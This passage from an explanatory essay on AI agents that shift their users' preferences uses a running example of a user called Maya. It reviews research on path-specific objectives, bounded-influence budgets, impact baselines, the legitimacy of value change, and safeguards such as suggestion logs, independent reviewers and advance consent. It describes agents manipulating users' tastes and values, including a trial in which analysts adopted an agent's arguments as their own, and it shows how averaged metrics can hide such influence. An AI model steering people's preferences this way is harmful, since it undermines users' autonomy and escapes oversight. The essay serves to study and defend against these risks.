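| Privileged reward, using their preferences at the start | Leave him alone | Push him to write | Leave her on the couch |
| Privileged reward, using the preferences the agent can create | Convert him | Leave him alone | Nudge her |
| ParetoUD | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | Leave her on the couch |

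None of these rules leads the agent to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious agent or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Removing the motive

Designers could also leave an agent free to affect people's preferences but remove its incentive to do so. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to score and easy to manipulate on purpose, as a person's political beliefs may be. The agent is scored on the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. To do this, designers estimate how the delicate part would have developed if the agent had followed some default behavior, and score each action as if the delicate part had developed that way.

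Suppose a year of beach breaks would give Maya 3 points of enjoyment and a varied year would give her 4. The beach year would also make her tastes simpler, which would earn the agent 5 more points later. An ordinary agent compares a total of 8 for the beach year with 4 for the varied year and books the beach. An agent with a path-specific objective leaves out the 5 points because they come from changing her tastes, so it compares 3 with 4 and books the varied year.

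A path-specific agent still responds to changes it didn't plan. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' tests, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in, while the path-specific agent walks the long way round. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path. It doesn't help them out of the water, since it earns nothing for that. Similarly, an agent with no motive to turn Maya against flying would still book trains once she had turned against it.

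Farquhar and colleagues also simulated a recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever topics they see. They estimated the default course of users' preferences in three ways: by simulating a recommender that chose at random, by assuming a simple rule for how preferences develop, and by holding preferences at their starting point. All three methods slowed preference drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. None stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some.

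The method is therefore safe only if influence the agent has no motive to exert does little harm, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove. It would have helped little in the case of Maya's beach breaks, because her agent had nothing to gain from narrowing her tastes.

### Capping the amount of change

Kanwal and Tran assume that influence is unavoidable and try to govern how it happens. In their framework, Constructive Alignment, a person's preferences have four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity (lasting commitments about who one is) and abstract values. On the same morning, Maya may want to stay in bed, plan to run three times a week, think of herself as a reliable parent and value her health. The agent tries to improve her well-being while meeting five conditions.

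| Condition | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The agent limits conflict between the layers | It doesn't fill her evenings with work she took on to support her family |
| Reflective endorsement | Looking back, she wouldn't prefer an alternative that was readily available | After a year, she is glad she took up running |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay within set limits of a baseline | Her taste in holidays moves only so far because of the agent |
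| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors behind her preferences don't grow | It doesn't leave her more convinced that trains always cost more |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain her wishes are, the more options the agent keeps open | It books refundable tickets in the months after the birth |

Converted Bob would pass the test of reflective endorsement, because he judges the outcome by the preferences he ends up with. It falls to bounded influence to protect him. Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the person's expected preferences with the agent and under the baseline:

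Δₜ = distance(expected θₜ with the agent, expected θₜ under the baseline)

They then require Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, to limit the speed of change, and ΣΔₜ ≤ B over the whole period, to limit the total.

The agent's influence needs both a monthly limit and a total limit. Suppose Maya's holiday preferences are measured on a scale from 0 (only mountains) to 1 (only beaches), and she would stay at 0.5 without the agent's influence. If the agent may shift her by at most 0.02 a month, it can't convert her suddenly, but it can move her to 0.74 after a year and to 1 after 25 months, and no single month would look alarming. If the total shift is also limited to 0.1, the agent has to stop after five months, at 0.6.

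That example limits how much new change the agent adds each month, which is how Kanwal and Tran describe the per-step limit. Their formula instead caps the gap itself at every moment, so with δ = 0.02, Maya could never move beyond 0.52. The total also adds up the gaps rather than the new changes. If Maya comes to like running 0.1 more than she would have, as she asked, and stays that way for five years, she uses 60 × 0.1 = 6 units of the budget, while a one-month craze of the same size uses 0.1. Designers who want the limits in the holiday example should cap the monthly increase in the gap and set a separate cap on the gap itself.

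Averaging can also hide influence. Suppose the agent's first bargain is equally likely to be a beach break or a mountain break, and Maya then keeps taking whichever kind came first. Before the first booking, her expected taste under this policy is 0.5, the same as without the agent, so the formula gives a gap of zero even though she is sure to end up at one extreme. The designers would have to compare the whole range of likely outcomes instead of the averages.

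Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the limits should be, and they report no experiments. They let the baseline vary with the task. For example, a teaching system might have to stay close to what a human tutor would do. If the baseline were a human coach, Maya's running plan would use little of the budget. Kanwal and Tran also concede that no intervention is a poor baseline if the path someone is already on reflects addiction or discrimination.

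### No untouched Maya

All these methods except privileged reward require knowing what the person would have been like without the agent. Maya has had her agent for three years, so there is no uninfluenced version of her to compare against.

Researchers who study the side effects of AI systems have the same problem with the physical world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) compares three baselines for measuring an agent's effects. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it didn't cause, so Maya's agent would resist her new priorities after the birth. The second baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. It avoids that problem but can reward "offsetting," in which the agent finishes its task and then undoes the result. For example, an agent rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt may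 put it back afterward, because the vase would have broken without the agent. *Low impact agency* (2023) adds that such an agent may try to reverse its past effects regardless of the harm, so an agent that had taught Maya to enjoy running might try to put her off it.

The stepwise baseline compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. This gives the agent no reason to undo old effects, but those effects also stop counting against it. If it shifts Maya's preferences by 0.02 every month, the measured influence is 0.02 each time, however far they have already moved. Doing nothing may also cause harm, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues. For example, if Maya's agent stopped in the third year, nobody would pay the nursery.

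Designers can't observe the true baseline, so they need substitutes. Maya could keep some decisions for herself, such as where to eat. If her taste in restaurants stays the same while her taste in holidays narrows, the agent may have caused the narrowing. But she now has a small child, which could also explain why only her taste in holidays changed. And an agent that runs her calendar affects where she eats, so even her restaurant choices aren't free of its influence.

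Maya could take a break from the agent. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomized experiment before the 2018 US election in which people who gave up Facebook followed the news less, became less politically polarized and reported greater well-being. A break can therefore reveal an influence, but it must last longer if the influence fades slowly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people's value priorities shifted sharply after a conversation with a language model and had receded by the next task. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, shifts in moral judgment persisted after 14 days, so a two-week break would be too short to remove them. Maya would also have to do all her own booking during the break, so she might pick whatever took the least effort.

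A comparison group of similar people without agents avoids both problems, but it can show only the average effect. Suppose the group averages 0.5 on the holiday scale with a standard deviation of 0.2, and Maya is at 0.65. About 23% of people without agents would score at least that high, so her score is no evidence that the agent moved her. Unless researchers assign agents at random, people who have them may also differ in other ways from people who don't. And if most people come to use agents, a comparison group will be hard to find.

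"Without the agent" can also mean several things. Carroll and colleagues note that studies of social media have compared a platform's recommendations with posts in date order, other recommenders, random recommendations and no platform at all. They add that researchers still disagree about which comparison is right. Without her agent, Maya would probably book through a travel website, whose rankings would influence her too.

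### What makes influence legitimate

The way a change came about might separate Diana from Bob, even if its size can't. Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems must neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor hold back legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by the process of change, not the resulting values. In her example, one person comes to love jazz by going to concerts for weeks because he suspects he is missing something, and another because a cult used drugs and psychological pressure on her. Only the first chose the process and could have stopped at any point. Ammann offers this test as a starting point, and she finds it hard to classify a third case, in which someone's video recommendations gradually fill up with jazz. Maya's beach breaks are much like that case, since nobody coerced her but she didn't set out to become a beach person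 either.

Another test is whether the person approves of the influence. According to Carroll and colleagues, L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off in their own later judgment. Because manipulation can produce that judgment, Richard Pettigrew requires people to approve both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his rule to a series of actions, but Pettigrew's version uses the person's overall judgment, which can give weight to how they feel at other times. Tired Diana may hate the next nudge and still think, on the whole, that she should get it. Pettigrew's rule would then permit the trainer to nudge her. It would also forbid the system to convert Bob, provided that natural Bob gives little weight to the views of the man he might become.

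*The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for some purpose, with Socratic philosophical inquiry, which it considers the only general model so far of changing people's views while preserving their autonomy. An agent following that model would ask Maya what bothers her about flying instead of making the case for trains. But questions influence people too. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the language model acted as a thinking partner that didn't name any values or push in any direction, and people's priorities still shifted about as much as in experiments designed to change them.

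Sharma and colleagues turned such ideas into instructions for rating real conversations. They didn't count it as distortion if a user adopted the AI's view after careful thought and felt it was authentically their own, or if the AI helped a user put into words a value they already held. These distinctions are sensible, but they depend heavily on how the change feels to the user. That feeling can be mistaken, as when analysts in the Anthropic Fellows trial took the agent's arguments for their own.

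A critic could object that each of these standards depends on somebody's values. Ammann's test prioritizes individual self-direction, so people who think family or a religious community should shape a person's values may reject it. Comparing Maya's preferences with those she would have had without an agent treats the influence of advertisements and employers as neutral. Surveying the public doesn't produce a neutral standard either. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that actively tries to influence its users, often because they wanted it to be unbiased. But some complained of a "white male eurocentric viewpoint" and others of a "woke/liberal" one, so an assistant that satisfied one group could easily look biased to the other.

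No standard is neutral, as the objection says, but some are still better than others. People who disagree about jazz or flying can still agree that nobody should drug Maya into a view. A company can also let her choose the standard for her own agent, so that the values built into it are at least hers. But they would be the values she held when she chose it, so she would need to review that choice too.

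### Safeguards in daily use

Maya's agent could record what it suggested before each of her preferences changed, and the record should include the options it left out. "You've come to prefer the beach" reads differently once Maya knows that the agent proposed 20 beach breaks and no mountain ones. She can't be expected to remember this herself. The Fellows trial shows why a record would help, though it didn't test one. But a record can't prove that the agent caused the change. If Maya began to like beaches because of her child, the agent would have proposed more of them afterward, so the order of events matters as much as the number of suggestions.

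A separate reviewer should read the record, because the agent may miss problems with its own suggestions. The reviewer could be a friend Maya trusts, an independent auditor or another AI model. A model from the same company may share the agent's biases, and the company may profit from them. Sharma and colleagues' study partly tested automated review, but its models rated one conversation at a time. To detect slow influence, a reviewer would have to compare the agent's suggestions with Maya's choices over many years.

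Regularly offering Maya options outside her usual range would let the agent check whether its understanding of her preferences is still right, but it does much less to prevent influence. The table uses the earlier model of her holidays, in which familiarity increases liking, to show the long-run results if the agent books the beach by default but sometimes offers her both.

| How often the agent offers both | Chance that she picks the beach when it does |
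|---|---|
| Every fifth break | 82% |
| Every second break | 76% |
| Every break | 50% |

Occasionally suggesting a mountain holiday to Maya is a useful check, but by then she mostly declines. Similarly, even random recommendations changed people's tastes in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. If Maya wants to keep an open mind about holidays, she probably has to choose most of them herself.

Advance consent suits the running plan better than any of these. Maya can tell the agent what she wants to change, which methods it may use, how far it may go and when it must stop. She might let it suggest three runs a week for six months and remind her how good she felt after the last one, but not exaggerate the health risks of staying in. In Kanwal and Tran's terms, she would give it a large budget for exercise and a small one for everything else. This avoids the problem with coaches and tutors,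 because the limit is loose only where she asked for help.

The case for such consent rests more on philosophical arguments like Pettigrew's than on experiments with AI agents. One weakness is that Maya can't foresee everything that running will change. She might join a club and drift away from her old friends, which she didn't agree to. Another is that she consented before the change, so the agent still needs her approval afterward. It should ask at a time when it isn't encouraging her to run. When the six months are up, it could stop suggesting runs for a few weeks and leave her Saturday mornings free. If she still goes running, she probably enjoys it.
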